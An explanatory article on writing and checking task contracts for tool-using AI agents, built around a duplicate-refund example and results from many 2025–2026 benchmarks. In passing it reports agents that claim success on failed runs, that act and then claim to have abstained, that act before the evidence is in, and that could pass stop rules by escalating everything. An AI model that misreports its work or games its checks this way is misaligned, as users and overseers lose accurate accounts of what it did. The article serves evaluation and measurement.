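# Contract-based success criteria for AI agents, and how to measure contract satisfaction

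## What a task contract is and what its satisfaction rate counts

A task contract is a list of checkable requirements that together define success for an AI agent on one task. It covers what the agent must produce, what it must do along the way and what it must leave alone. The contract satisfaction rate is the share of the agent's attempts that meet every requirement.

An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as database queries or shell commands, over several steps. Its tool calls change things outside the conversation, such as a file, a customer record or a bank balance. A run is one attempt at one task. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in that run, and the final state is the condition of the files, records or systems when the run ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight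 booking. The trajectory may end with the agent writing "Your flight has been booked" even if the final state includes no reservation in the database.

Take a support agent at an online shop. A customer has paid $40 twice for one order and wants the second payment back. A contract for this task could have five clauses:

- **R1.** The agent verifies the customer's identity before any refund.
- **R2.** It refunds exactly $40, on the right order.
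- **R3.** It changes no other record.
- **R4.** It tells the customer the amount.
- **R5.** If it cannot read the payment record, it escalates the case to a person and refunds nothing.

Each clause needs a checker, which is the code, model or person that decides whether the agent met it. The checkers for R2 and R3 examine the final state, and the checker for R4 examines the messages. The checker for R1 needs the trajectory, because a correct refund leaves the same payment record whether the identity check came before or after it. R5 applies only in some runs, and R2 does not apply in those runs.

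### Why a reference answer is not enough

The simplest way to grade a language model is to compare its answer with one reference answer. This works for a question like "What is the capital of Peru?" but not for a refund request, where "I've returned $40 to your card" and "Your duplicate payment of $40.00 is on its way back" are both good replies and an exact match accepts at most one.

Rigid matching can also reject correct numerical answers. Anthropic describes a grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, that rejected 96.12 because the reference was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the ambiguous task descriptions and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. Rigid matching was only one of several causes of the 53-point difference, but the original score clearly depended in large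 part on the test. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which presents a method for specifying company agents, replaces the single right answer with a class of acceptable outcomes.

Grading the reply alone also errs in the other direction, by passing runs in which the agent gave a correct reply but took a wrong action. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has 555 customer-service and sales tasks in which agents change records in a simulated company database, and each task has its own contract. Across four systems, the reply check alone gave scores 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the full contract did. In one run, the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The reply, the tool calls and their order all passed, and only the check on the final state caught the error, because the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

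### Design by contract

Writing such requirements as clauses comes from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, called it design by contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains it with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and has no side longer than 2 metres, and must pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it across the city within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier has no obligation to deliver it.

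The client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine itself. A precondition must hold before the routine starts, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. In Meyer's example, a routine attaches a new node to a tree. The precondition is that the new node exists, and the postcondition is that the current node is now its parent and has one more child than before. The bug is in the client if the precondition fails and in the routine if the postcondition fails. This division mattered to Meyer because he was arguing against "defensive programming", in which every piece of code checks everything. He thought the redundant checks added complexity and therefore more places for bugs.

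Meyer also used invariants, properties that hold for every object of a given type. An invariant in his sense must be true when a program creates the object and after each public operation on it, but it may be false during an operation. For agents, the word usually has a stricter meaning, a condition that must hold throughout the run. If an agent edits the wrong order, notices, and restores it, the agent has broken R3 in the stricter sense but not in Meyer's, if we treat the whole run as one operation.

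The other clauses fit Meyer's terms fairly well. R2 and R4 are postconditions. R1 is a precondition of the refund call, and the agent must ensure it holds because the agent makes that call. Meyer's contracts also protect the supplier by setting the minimum that is acceptable, so the courier isn't liable for work outside the agreed scope. Similarly, an agent that meets R1 to R5 but never apologises has satisfied the contract, even if the shop would have liked an apology. A run that passes every clause but misses what the requester wanted is a false pass.

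### What the environment owes and what the agent owes

Engineers of embedded systems, the computers inside cars and aircraft, needed a more general version. A manufacturer buys whole subsystems from different suppliers and has to know in advance which of them answers for which failure. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, defined a contract as a pair (A, G). A is the assumption, which covers what the component's environment must supply. G is the guarantee (they call it the promise), which covers what the component must then do. Both are sets of possible behaviours. If M is the set of behaviours the component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

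M ∩ A ⊆ G

The component must meet the guarantee whenever the assumption holds, and nothing it does while the assumption fails can count against it. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) later covered these assume-guarantee contracts at book length.

A run satisfies a contract whenever the contract's assumptions fail, and this can inflate the satisfaction rate. For example, an agent might run the refund task 100 times under a contract that assumes a readable payment record. The payment service is down in 30 runs, and the agent does everything right in 60 of the other 70. All 30 outage runs count as satisfying the contract, whatever the agent did in them, so the rate is 90%. Excluding them gives 60 out of 70, or 86%. The first figure rises as outages become more frequent, even if the agent performs no better, so it is a poor measure of the agent.

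In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) avoid this by returning one verdict when the environment has broken an assumption and another when the agent has broken a guarantee. Their monitor checks an agent's tool calls against rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. In their example, which is also a refund, the policy service must supply valid authorization data, and if it does, the agent must refund only within the authorized limit.

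They also distinguish an assumption from a trigger inside the guarantee, which is an event during the run that creates a new duty. R5 is such a trigger. The contract's author could have assumed a readable payment record and excused the agent whenever that assumption failed, but R5 makes handling the outage part of the job. If the agent escalates correctly in 12 of the 30 outage runs and guesses in the other 18, its satisfaction rate under R1 to R5 is 72%. The same 100 runs therefore score 90%, 86% or 72%, depending on how the contract treats an outage.

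Song's reason for preferring something like R5 is that a failed lookup does not show that there was nothing to find. An agent that cannot reach the payment record and tells the customer there was no second charge has made up a fact. Under Song's method, the agent must either withhold a conclusion or escalate, and must name what is missing.

### Contracts around language models

Neither tradition had to deal with a component that may behave differently each time it runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) says that design by contract does not transfer directly to agents because they are specified by prompts rather than types and their execution is partly random. As a result, according to *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a postcondition on a model's reply never holds by construction, but only where the surrounding program checks it.

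Their study examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model. For each place, one AI agent worked out which constraints the call needed, without seeing the code, another extracted the constraints that the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the steps. At 82% of the places, the program had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of the places met the whole expected contract. What a call needs is partly a judgment, so the 5.3% figure would change with a more lenient analyst. It also describes places in source code and can't be read as a share of successful runs. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the existence of checks as evidence that they are the right ones.

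In *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, Leoveanu-Condrei (2025) builds the checks into a software layer around each model call. The layer tests the input against its type and preconditions, has the model generate an output, and tests the output against the postconditions. When a test fails, the layer can put the error message into a new prompt and try again, up to a set limit. If the retries run out, the program can continue with the unverified output or with a safe default. Because any call may fail, Leoveanu-Condrei assigns the contract a success probability, estimated as the share of N independent runs in which all the contract's conditions pass.

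The paper also proposes that any two agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. It says they may still differ in success probability, running cost, and "potential" to satisfy more complex conditions. This idea is useful when a company wants to swap an expensive model for a cheap one, because the company can test whether the cheap model satisfies the same contracts.

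Agents that are equivalent with respect to those contracts can still differ in important ways. Without R3 in the refund contract, an agent that returns the $40 and then closes the customer's account would be equivalent to one that returns the $40 and stops. Even with R3, the equivalence doesn't cover anything the clauses omit, such as a rude tone. Equivalent agents can also differ in how often they meet the contract. One might meet it in 99 runs out of 100 and the other in 60, and most shops would notice that difference first.

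Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, points out that the layer also covers only single model calls, not a whole session. R1 shows why this matters. The identity check and the refund may each be a valid call, but the agent may have made them in the wrong order. A checker limited to the input and output of one call cannot detect this. Bhardwaj therefore wrote contracts for entire sessions, with invariants that must hold over time, rules about which actions the agent may take, and procedures for recovering from minor violations. Song's adaptation also covers the whole trajectory. Its preconditions are the evidence and authority the agent must have, and its invariants are prohibitions that a control outside the model enforces.

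### The rate and its other names

For a set of scored runs, the definition is a plain fraction:

contract satisfaction rate = (scored runs that satisfied their contract) ÷ (all scored runs)

Under strict satisfaction, which is one way of combining clauses, a run satisfies its contract when every applicable clause passes. An agent that verifies the customer, refunds the $40 and changes nothing else still fails the run if it forgets to mention the amount. That failure counts the same in the satisfaction rate as refunding $4,000 to a stranger.

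We also need a rule for which runs are scored. Banerjee and colleagues exclude runs that broke because of the test infrastructure, but keep the model's own failures, such as calls to tools that don't exist. In their main comparison they excluded no runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied the contract on 451 of 555 tasks (81.26%).

"Contract satisfaction rate" is not a standard metric, and papers report similar quantities under several names, including "completion rate". Banerjee and colleagues call theirs "strict success". *Salesforce Koa* (2026), which describes a language model for business agents, applies the same all-or-nothing rule to 97 tasks and calls the result "Task Success Rate". In *ContractBench* (2026), the "success rate" is the share of 99 runs, three on each of 33 tasks, in which the log of the agent's web requests satisfies the contract. That contract covers only whether the agent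 used data that was still valid and passed it on unaltered, so 80% there is hardly comparable to 80% on customer-service tasks. Bhardwaj reports 88 to 100% "hard constraint compliance", which excludes soft constraints, those an agent may break and then repair.

The words "contract" and "satisfaction" can also mislead. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses "contract" to mean a deal with a payment schedule that two language models negotiate, and examines whether each side gains by keeping to it. Satisfying a contract is also different from satisfying a user. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that talk to simulated users, compared satisfaction ratings with task success. Of the conversations rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed at the task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate across the whole, deliberately stratified sample.

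## Writing the contract: from a request to checkable clauses

A customer who writes "I've been charged twice, can you sort it out?" has not mentioned identity checks, payment records or other people's orders. Somebody has to supply those clauses before anyone can count the agent's work as a success or a failure. Song's method puts them in a version-controlled document, the "behavior contract". Filled in for the refund, the main fields look like this:

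| Field | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The manager who answers for refunds |
| Trigger | A customer reports a duplicate charge |
| Required evidence | The customer's identity, both charges, any earlier refund |
| Acceptable outcomes | A $40 refund on the right order and a message with the amount, or an escalation |
| Prohibitions | A refund before the identity check, a change to any other record |
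| Clarify, abstain, escalate | Ask which order if several fit; refund nothing if the payment record is unreadable, and pass the case to a person |
| Acceptance bar | How often the agent must meet each rule before release |

### One decision and one owner

Song limits each contract to one consequential decision, with one trigger, one set of evidence, one limit on the agent's authority and one accountable owner. A change in any of these requires a separate contract. Suppose the same customer also wants to cancel a subscription. The cancellation needs its own contract because the agent must consult the subscription terms, and a different manager may be accountable for cancellations. Separate contracts also make the satisfaction rate easier to interpret. Under strict satisfaction, a combined contract would fail a run in which the agent handled the refund correctly but botched the cancellation,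 and the rate wouldn't show which task the agent does badly.

The business owner approves the intended behaviour, and an engineering lead helps write the evidence requirements. Song wants both to take part because they often mean different things by "done" and tend to discover this during a demo. A draft becomes an approved contract only through their review.

Each rule has a permanent identifier. If the shop later wants the agent to tell customers when the money will arrive as well as the amount, the author retires R4 and gives the replacement a new number. An old trajectory marked "failed R4" then still refers to the rule in force at the time.

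### Listing the evidence

Clauses R1 to R5 have a gap. An agent could verify the customer, take the customer's word about the second charge and refund $40. If the customer happened to be right, the run would pass. The evidence field closes this gap with a sixth clause:

- **R6.** Before the refund, the agent establishes that the second charge duplicates the first and that the shop has not already returned it.

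What counts as "establishes"? Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give a definition that suits a contract. For an action a, let R(a) be the set of facts that the agent needs first. Then

Supported(a) ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a

A fact counts as established only if it appeared in the task or in an earlier tool result, and only for the thing it describes. If the agent has read only that one charge is $49.99, refunding $49.99 for the other charge is unsupported, even if that amount is correct.

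Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. In tasks that called for exactly one action, the agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of the runs where they attempted the action, depending on the combination. When they waited for the evidence, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. A contract without an evidence clause would not check the step where these agents most often went wrong.

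The evidence list must also cover exceptions. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of tasks with the same request, where a difference in the records decides whether the agent may act. In one pair, the agent is asked to release a shipment for a cancelled order. This is normally forbidden, but in one version the order has an approved reactivation record, which makes the release legitimate. A clause that forbade releasing any cancelled order would wrongly fail an agent that released this one.

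An author can also require evidence that the company doesn't have. Song's teams therefore inspect real records before they settle the contract, particularly to see how each system stores a zero, an empty field and a failed read. If a source is unavailable, the owner can have it repaired, narrow the contract or add a rule requiring the agent to abstain.

### A missing record is not a zero

Song demonstrates the most important evidence rule with a small program that divides 600 kW of electrical demand between two data centres, F-A and F-B. F-B has 400 kW available, and the record for F-A is missing. The first version uses a common coding shortcut that turns a missing value into zero. It allocates 400 kW and reports a shortage of 200 kW, although F-A might have had plenty of power. The second version checks the records first. It returns "insufficient evidence", names F-A as the site with the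 missing record and allocates nothing.

In a companion test, F-A does have a record, which lists 0 kW. Both versions now correctly allocate 400 kW and report a 200 kW shortage. The shortcut version does the same arithmetic in both tests, so a checker given only the numbers could not tell the false shortage from the real one.

This case involved no language model, so it shows that ordinary code can check the rule (the tests took under 0.05 seconds) but not how often agents break it. Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action tasks, and three agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the completed runs. When Zhang and colleagues hid facts that determined whether an action was allowed, the share of tasks with at least one prohibited action rose from 3.0% to 21.0% for GPT-6-Luna and from 5.3% to 33.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Each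 task had several chances to fail in those higher figures, because the researchers hid different facts in different runs. GPT-6-Luna's failure rate averaged 7.9% across the hidden-fact conditions. GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are small, fast models, so larger ones may do better.

Song's contract gives each piece of required evidence one of four statuses: resolved with a value, empty match, lookup error or stale. Song's rule about withholding a conclusion or escalating applies to every required item that is not resolved. An empty match means that the search worked and found nothing, which might itself be good evidence. For example, a search that finds no second charge might show that there was none. Song lets whoever writes the contract decide, for each source, whether an empty match counts as evidence of absence.

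The deciding factor is what the source covers. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, write S(q) for the scope of the question and S(E) for the scope of the evidence. Finding nothing justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Otherwise the answer is "unknown". If the agent searches all card payments and the customer made the second payment through PayPal, the search is complete but doesn't cover the question.

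Language models often answer "no" when the evidence does not settle the question. Qwen3.5-9B did so 37.2% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B 76.0%. Stating the rule in the prompt cut Claude's figure to 13.3%, but Claude also answered "unknown" more often when the evidence was complete (19.6%, up from 11.8%). Listing in R6 the payment systems that the agent must search therefore seems safer than telling it to "check thoroughly".

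The same mistake can occur in scoring. *DAAF* (2026), which presents a method for locating failures in agent systems, reports that filling unavailable signals with zeros lowered the area under the ROC curve from 74% to 48% on a balanced test set. This area measures ranking accuracy, and chance is 50%. Filling the gaps with averages worked as well as marking them as missing, so the drop came specifically from the zeros.

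### Prescribing steps or outcomes

The author next describes the results that count as success. One option is to write out a procedure, which for the refund might be to verify the customer, open the order, open the first charge, open the second charge, issue the refund and send the message. A procedure is easy to write and check, but it rejects a lot of good work. The four steps before the refund can come in 24 orders, and the procedure accepts only one of them.

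The other option is to describe only the final state, in which $40 has been refunded on the right order and nothing else has changed. All 24 orderings of the steps then pass, but so does an agent that refunds the $40 without verifying the customer or reading anything, as long as the customer happens to be telling the truth.

The refund contract needs something in between. R1 and R6 require certain steps to happen before the refund and leave the rest of the sequence open. The message must also come after the refund, because the agent should report what the payment system did rather than what it was expected to do. If the shop's privacy rules forbid opening a customer's order before the identity check, the author can add that rule, which leaves 12 permitted sequences for the first four steps. Song and Lin and colleagues both take this approach, and neither penalises an agent for choosing a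 different valid sequence.

A useful test for a proposed step is to imagine two runs that leave identical records, one with the step and one without it. If the shop would accept both, the step doesn't belong in the contract. An identity check before a refund passes this test because the shop would object to skipping it even if the customer was genuine, but a rule about which charge the agent opens first fails because the shop would accept any order.

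R6 also describes facts without naming any tools. Song keeps tool names, test scripts and alert settings in separate files that refer to the contract's rules. Because the contract never refers to those files, engineers can rename a payment tool without asking the refunds manager to approve a new contract.

A class of acceptable outcomes can be large. In another of Song's power tests, demand is 1,300 kW, site F-A can supply up to 1,000 kW, and site F-B can supply up to 500 kW. Any split in which F-A supplies 800 to 1,000 kW and F-B covers the rest is correct, so there are 201 correct answers in whole kilowatts. Song's checker accepts them all because it tests whether the total meets demand and whether each site stays within its limit. A checker that stored one correct answer would reject the other 200.

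### Prohibitions and reasons to stop

The contract also lists prohibitions, because an agent can reach an acceptable outcome and still do damage on the way. Prohibitions need to be written as carefully as outcomes. For example, R3 prohibits the agent from changing any other record. If the refund tool automatically adds a line to the shop's accounts, a checker that applies R3 literally will fail every correct refund. The contract's author should list the records that a refund is supposed to change and prohibit changes to the rest. Some of Song's sample prohibitions concern conduct, such as altering text that a user submitted or following instructions hidden in it.

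The contract must also cover cases where the agent should stop. Song separates three responses that people often lump together. The agent clarifies when it asks the requester about an ambiguous request, such as when the customer has three orders for $40. It abstains when it withholds a conclusion or action because evidence is missing, stale or contradictory, and says so. It escalates when it passes the decision to an accountable person. R5 combines the last two, since the agent refunds nothing and a person takes over. Keeping the responses separate helps the shop diagnose problems, because clarification points to an unclear request and abstention to a problem with the evidence, which need different fixes.

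Rules about stopping are easy to cheat, because an agent that escalates everything will never make a bad refund. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and hold back in the other, and the two differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the records. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

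The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. They did best when a necessary tool was missing (67% of pairs) and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The refund contract should therefore pair R5 with a duty to finish the job, so that escalation counts as a failure when the payment record is readable and shows a duplicate.

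Liu and colleagues also found that what an agent tells the user doesn't always match what it does. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took no forbidden action but never clearly declined or asked for clarification. In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have abstained. R5 therefore needs to check both the payment record and the message. If it checked only the payment record, an agent could still pass after stopping silently and leaving the customer waiting.

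The last field is the acceptance bar. Song's template requires the agent to meet safety and abstention rules in every repeated trial, and gives 95% as an example target for ordinary outcomes. It also allows limits on time, cost and tool calls. The owner should set these numbers before seeing the agent's results, because an owner who has already seen a score of 88% may be tempted to lower the target to match. Song similarly forbids an automatic optimizer from changing the criteria it is scored on.

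### From rules to scenarios and test cases

The condition "if it cannot read the payment record" is clear enough for a contract but too general to run as a test. Song puts the details in two further layers. A scenario describes a situation and the expected outcome in plain language. A test case adds the actual data, such as an order number, two charges and a simulated timeout from the payment service.

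In one of Song's scenarios, an agent moderates product reviews. A customer asks whether a review meets the guidelines while the service that holds them is down. When the agent admits this, the customer presses it for a best guess. The agent should keep the review unpublished, explain the problem and send the review to a person. In a refund version, the customer could respond to the outage with "just look at my bank statement". If the contract's author hasn't decided whether a customer's screenshot counts as evidence, writing this scenario will reveal the omission.

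One scenario can test several rules and can have many test cases. Song asks for four kinds of scenario: ordinary, borderline, failure (such as missing data), and hostile. An automatic check confirms that every rule has at least one scenario and one checker. Adding a scenario doesn't change the contract's version, because the required behaviour stays the same.

The layers also help to find bad rules. Before a team relies on a set of real cases, at least two experts label a sample independently. If they keep disagreeing about whether R6 requires the agent to look for earlier refunds in store credit, the wording of R6 is probably the problem, and the rule goes back to its owner. This doesn't require a large platform. Song's smallest useful version has one contract, roughly 8 to 20 scenarios, tests of the surrounding controls, one repeatable test run, and production records that name the contract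 version.

### What happens to unstated preconditions

Song warns that a coding assistant working from an ordinary requirements document fills every gap with its own default, and that nobody reviews those defaults until one fails. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) measured a version of this problem on 364 small programming tasks. One task is to calculate the lateral surface area of a cone from its radius and height, which should both be positive. The reference program checks this, but the usual tests never supply a negative radius. Without the checks, a program given a radius of −3 and a height of 4 returns an area of about −47 and reports no error.

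The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections whose reference programs already contained such checks. The researchers had a language model rewrite each task description to state the contract's conditions in words. To find inputs that broke chosen conditions and met the others, they had a language model translate the conditions into logical formulas, then used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas.

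A contract with n conditions can be broken in 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. The cone has four conditions (both inputs must be numbers, and both must be positive), so it has 15. The solver discards impossible combinations, such as a radius that is positive but not a number. The researchers then ran the reference program twice on each remaining input. The program had to run normally with the checks removed and fail the intended check with them in place. This excluded inputs that would crash the program for unrelated reasons and reduced the set from 419 tasks to 364.

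Lim and colleagues tested five open models with three prompts: the original description, the description with the conditions stated, and the description with both the conditions and a few examples of invalid inputs. The first number in each table cell is pass@1, the share of tasks on which one generated program passed the ordinary tests. The second is the paper's "contract satisfaction rate", the share of invalid inputs that the generated programs rejected.

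| Model | Original description | Conditions stated | Conditions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B distilled version) | 80.8% / 0% | 73.3% / 27.2% | 70.9% / 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 81.8% / 0% | 74.8% / 22.7% | 69.6% / 48.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.4% / 0% | 71.3% / 40.7% | 73.0% / 50.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76.0% / 0% | 70.8% / 38.2% | 73.2% / 50.9% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 74.8% / 0% | 70.6% / 24.3% | 69.7% / 51.8% |

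The second number is a rate over inputs, so it isn't comparable with the share of agent runs that satisfy a task contract. The zeros are also a little unfair to the models, because nobody had asked them to reject anything. For the same reason, they are useful to a contract's author, since they show that none of the five models added the missing checks unprompted. The ordinary tests didn't detect the omission.

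Stating the conditions helped less than one might expect. In one task, the description required a non-empty string and a second string of length one. DeepSeek's program checked both lengths but not whether the inputs were strings, apparently because the model treated "string" as background. When given examples of invalid inputs, such as the number 2.0, the model added the missing checks. These are small models from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably do much better, but the result still supports pairing each clause with a scenario that violates it.

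Adding conditions and examples to the prompt produced more checks, but it also lowered pass@1 for every model compared with the original description. Gemma 3's score fell by 12 points. In one task, a model added the right input checks but got the main calculation wrong. Anyone who tightens a contract should therefore also keep measuring how well the model does the ordinary task.

Existing contracts can be wrong too. Lim and colleagues started with 542 tasks that had reference checks and used a language model to assess whether the checks matched the task descriptions. The model rated 88% as matching. The figure for the other 12% depends on that model's judgment, but it is a reason to review any contract, even one from a respected benchmark.

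### Letting a model write the first draft

Writing clauses by hand is slow, so an obvious shortcut is to have a language model draft them. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash drafted a contract for each task from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. Each contract specified which actions the agent may take, which it must take, where important values such as a recipient's address may come from, and how to confirm completion.

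One human annotator wrote a reference contract for each task and a second verified it, both without seeing the model's draft. Of the 97 drafts, 86 did not differ materially from the reference and 6 expressed the same limits in another form. The other 5 were too strict, and none was too lax.

People will probably notice an overly strict clause when they read the good runs it failed, but they have less reason to read the bad runs that an overly lax clause passed. If each of the five strict drafts made its task impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score about 95%, and its failures would be easy to investigate.

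Although none of the 97 drafts was lax, the true rate could still be about 3%, if we treat the tasks as a random sample. The drafts were weakest on the rules about where values may come from, matching the references 81% to 83% of the time in three of the four task areas and 100% in travel. Some of the mismatches were harmless differences in form.

I expect worse results on a request like the customer's. The benchmark tasks had well-described tools and a known correct solution, which the annotators could consult. A model can infer from a refund tool that the agent may issue refunds, but it can't infer from the tool's description that the shop wants an identity check first or that unreadable payment records should go to a person. The refunds manager has to supply those rules, whoever writes the first draft.

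## Checking the result: outputs, final state and judged criteria

After the refunds manager approves the clauses, an engineer chooses a checker for each one. For R4, which requires the agent to tell the customer the amount, a program could search the reply for "$40", or an LLM judge (a language model used as a checker) could read it. For R2, the checker could look at the reply, the log of tool calls or the payment record. The choice of evidence matters because an agent may call the refund tool, get an error, and still tell the customer the money is on its way.

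| Check | What a pass establishes | How it can wrongly pass a refund | How it can wrongly fail one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The output has the required shape | The amount field contains $400 | The reply uses a valid layout that the checker doesn't recognise |
| Value | A value matches the expected one | The right amount went to the wrong order | The checker expects "$40.00" and finds "40" |
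| Final state | The named records are correct at the end | The agent never verified the customer | The shop has two valid ways to record a refund |
| Unchanged records | Nothing else differs in the records compared | The damage is in a table that the checker ignores | An automatic timestamp counts as a change |
| LLM judge | A model thinks the text meets the criterion | The reply describes a refund that never happened | The judge misreads an unusual but clear reply |

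### Formats and values

Format checks take little effort and are usually right about an output's shape, but they don't test whether its content is correct. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes checkers automatically, and gives an example from a scientific task about finding damage on a plate. The coding agent OpenCode wrote a checker that tested only the program's interface, and it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The Veritas system's checker put damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

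A value check needs a correct expected value, which can be hard to get. In another *Veritas* case, two AI coding tools wrote checkers that relied on a guess at the exact answer and rejected the benchmark's own reference solution. In a third, Claude Code wrote a checker that rejected a correct flight booking with one free bag. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found the rule that ties the bag allowance to membership, and its new checker accepted the booking. The expected value should therefore come from the rules and records, and the reference solution should pass before anyone uses the check on an agent.

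The author also has to decide how much tolerance to allow. A margin of 0.01 is sensible for a measured accuracy of 96.12, but a refund should be right to the cent. Data types matter too, because the text "40" and the number 40 look identical on a screen but a payment program may treat them differently. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a run in which every visible step seemed to succeed and the agent reported success. Only a database check that distinguished data types found the failure.

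### Data that must arrive in time and unaltered

Some values must match exactly. For example, a cloud storage service may give an agent a download link that works for 30 seconds and contains a cryptographic signature. The service will reject the link if the agent uses it too late or changes one character. *ContractBench*, from May 2026, calls these requirements an observation contract because they come with data that a tool returned during the run.

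The definition has four parts: the data o, the time of issue t₀, the lifetime τ and an integrity test π. If the agent submits data o′ at time t′, it satisfies the contract when

t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ and π(o′) = 1

The integrity test compares SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that in practice differ whenever the data differ. The two conditions are independent. Fetching a fresh link solves lateness, but the agent can still corrupt it.

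More than two thirds of the benchmark's 33 tasks test both conditions. In one example, the agent receives three links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. All three downloads begin in time if the agent starts with the 10-second link, but if it works down from the 60-second link, it reaches the 10-second link after 16 seconds, when that link has expired. In another, the link contains a 256-character query and the agent's tool accepts only 200 characters. The agent fails if it submits the shortened link, but succeeds if it stores the link and passes a short reference to it.

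Time runs on a virtual clock, so a slow internet connection can't make a link expire. The validators ignore what the agent says about its work. Before admitting each task, the researchers ran a reference solution on ten versions of it, and all 330 runs passed.

They tested 38 models. The table shows the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions (B stands for billions of parameters):

| Family | Share of runs that satisfied the contract |
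|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.6: 77.8%; Sonnet 4.5: 69.7% |
| GPT | GPT-5.2: 74.7%; GPT-5: 70.7%; GPT-5.1: 48.5%; GPT-4o: 23.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397B: 70.7%; 27B: 64.6%; 9B: 56.6%; 4B: 0% |
| MiniMax | M2.5: 62.6%; M2.1: 60.6%; M2: 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro: 51.5%; Flash: 19.2% |
| Mistral | Small 4: 42.4%; Ministral 14B: 28.3%, 8B: 19.2%, 3B: 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 26B: 38.4%; 31B: 37.4%; E4B: 17.2%; E2B: 7.1% |
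| Qwen 2.5 | 72B: 23.2%; 32B and smaller: 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B: 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B: 0% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, so 77.8% is a poor guide to how today's best models would score. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share a base model and differ in the training that followed, yet GPT-5.1 scored 22 points lower than GPT-5. The drop was largest on tasks that required passing data on unaltered, where the average score fell from 80% to 47%. A company that upgrades its model can lose an ability like this without noticing, unless it reruns the contract tests.

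Qwen 3.5 4B gave up after one or two failed attempts, before any contract test applied, so its 0% doesn't show that it altered links or used them late. No model ever passed a task that required it to reproduce an 8,192-byte link from earlier in the conversation. The researchers think better software, such as software that keeps the link outside the conversation, would help more here than better models. A pass shows only that the agent handled the link properly, and the link may still lead to the wrong file.

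### The final state

Whether the agent got the right file or refunded the right order depends on the final state, and the agent's own report is poor evidence of that state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. Among agent designs that explicitly announce when they have finished, the agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failures.

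One way to check the final state is to compare the whole database with a reference copy of the expected result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, such as returns and insurance claims. The comparison lets the agent choose how to do the task, and it detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. It works less well when a task has several acceptable final states, as in Song's example about dividing electrical demand.

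The other way is to test only specified fields. A checker for R2 might test that the order shows a refund of $40 and ignore everything else. This accepts any valid variation in the other fields, but it also misses any damage to them.

Neither method shows how the records became correct, so R1 needs a check on the order of actions. A database can also answer a question that the conversation leaves unanswered. In one case from *Veritas*, the database contained no record of an identity check, but OpenCode's checker accepted the run because the customer's date of birth appeared in the dialogue.

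State checkers can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) found a benchmark grader that reset the database, replayed the reference solution to work out the expected state, and never restored the agent's final state. Any later read of the database returned the reference solution's changes instead of the agent's. Scoring the same finished run twice would have exposed the bug, because the second score would be based on the wrong records.

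### Records that must stay unchanged

R2 specifies what must change, and R3 rules out any other change. R3 is known in program specification as a frame condition, and benchmarks seem to test it less thoroughly than R2. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs on the two benchmarks, introduced errors by hand and looked at which ones the checkers missed. The checkers caught every confirmed omission and wrong value, and the only errors they missed were extra changes.

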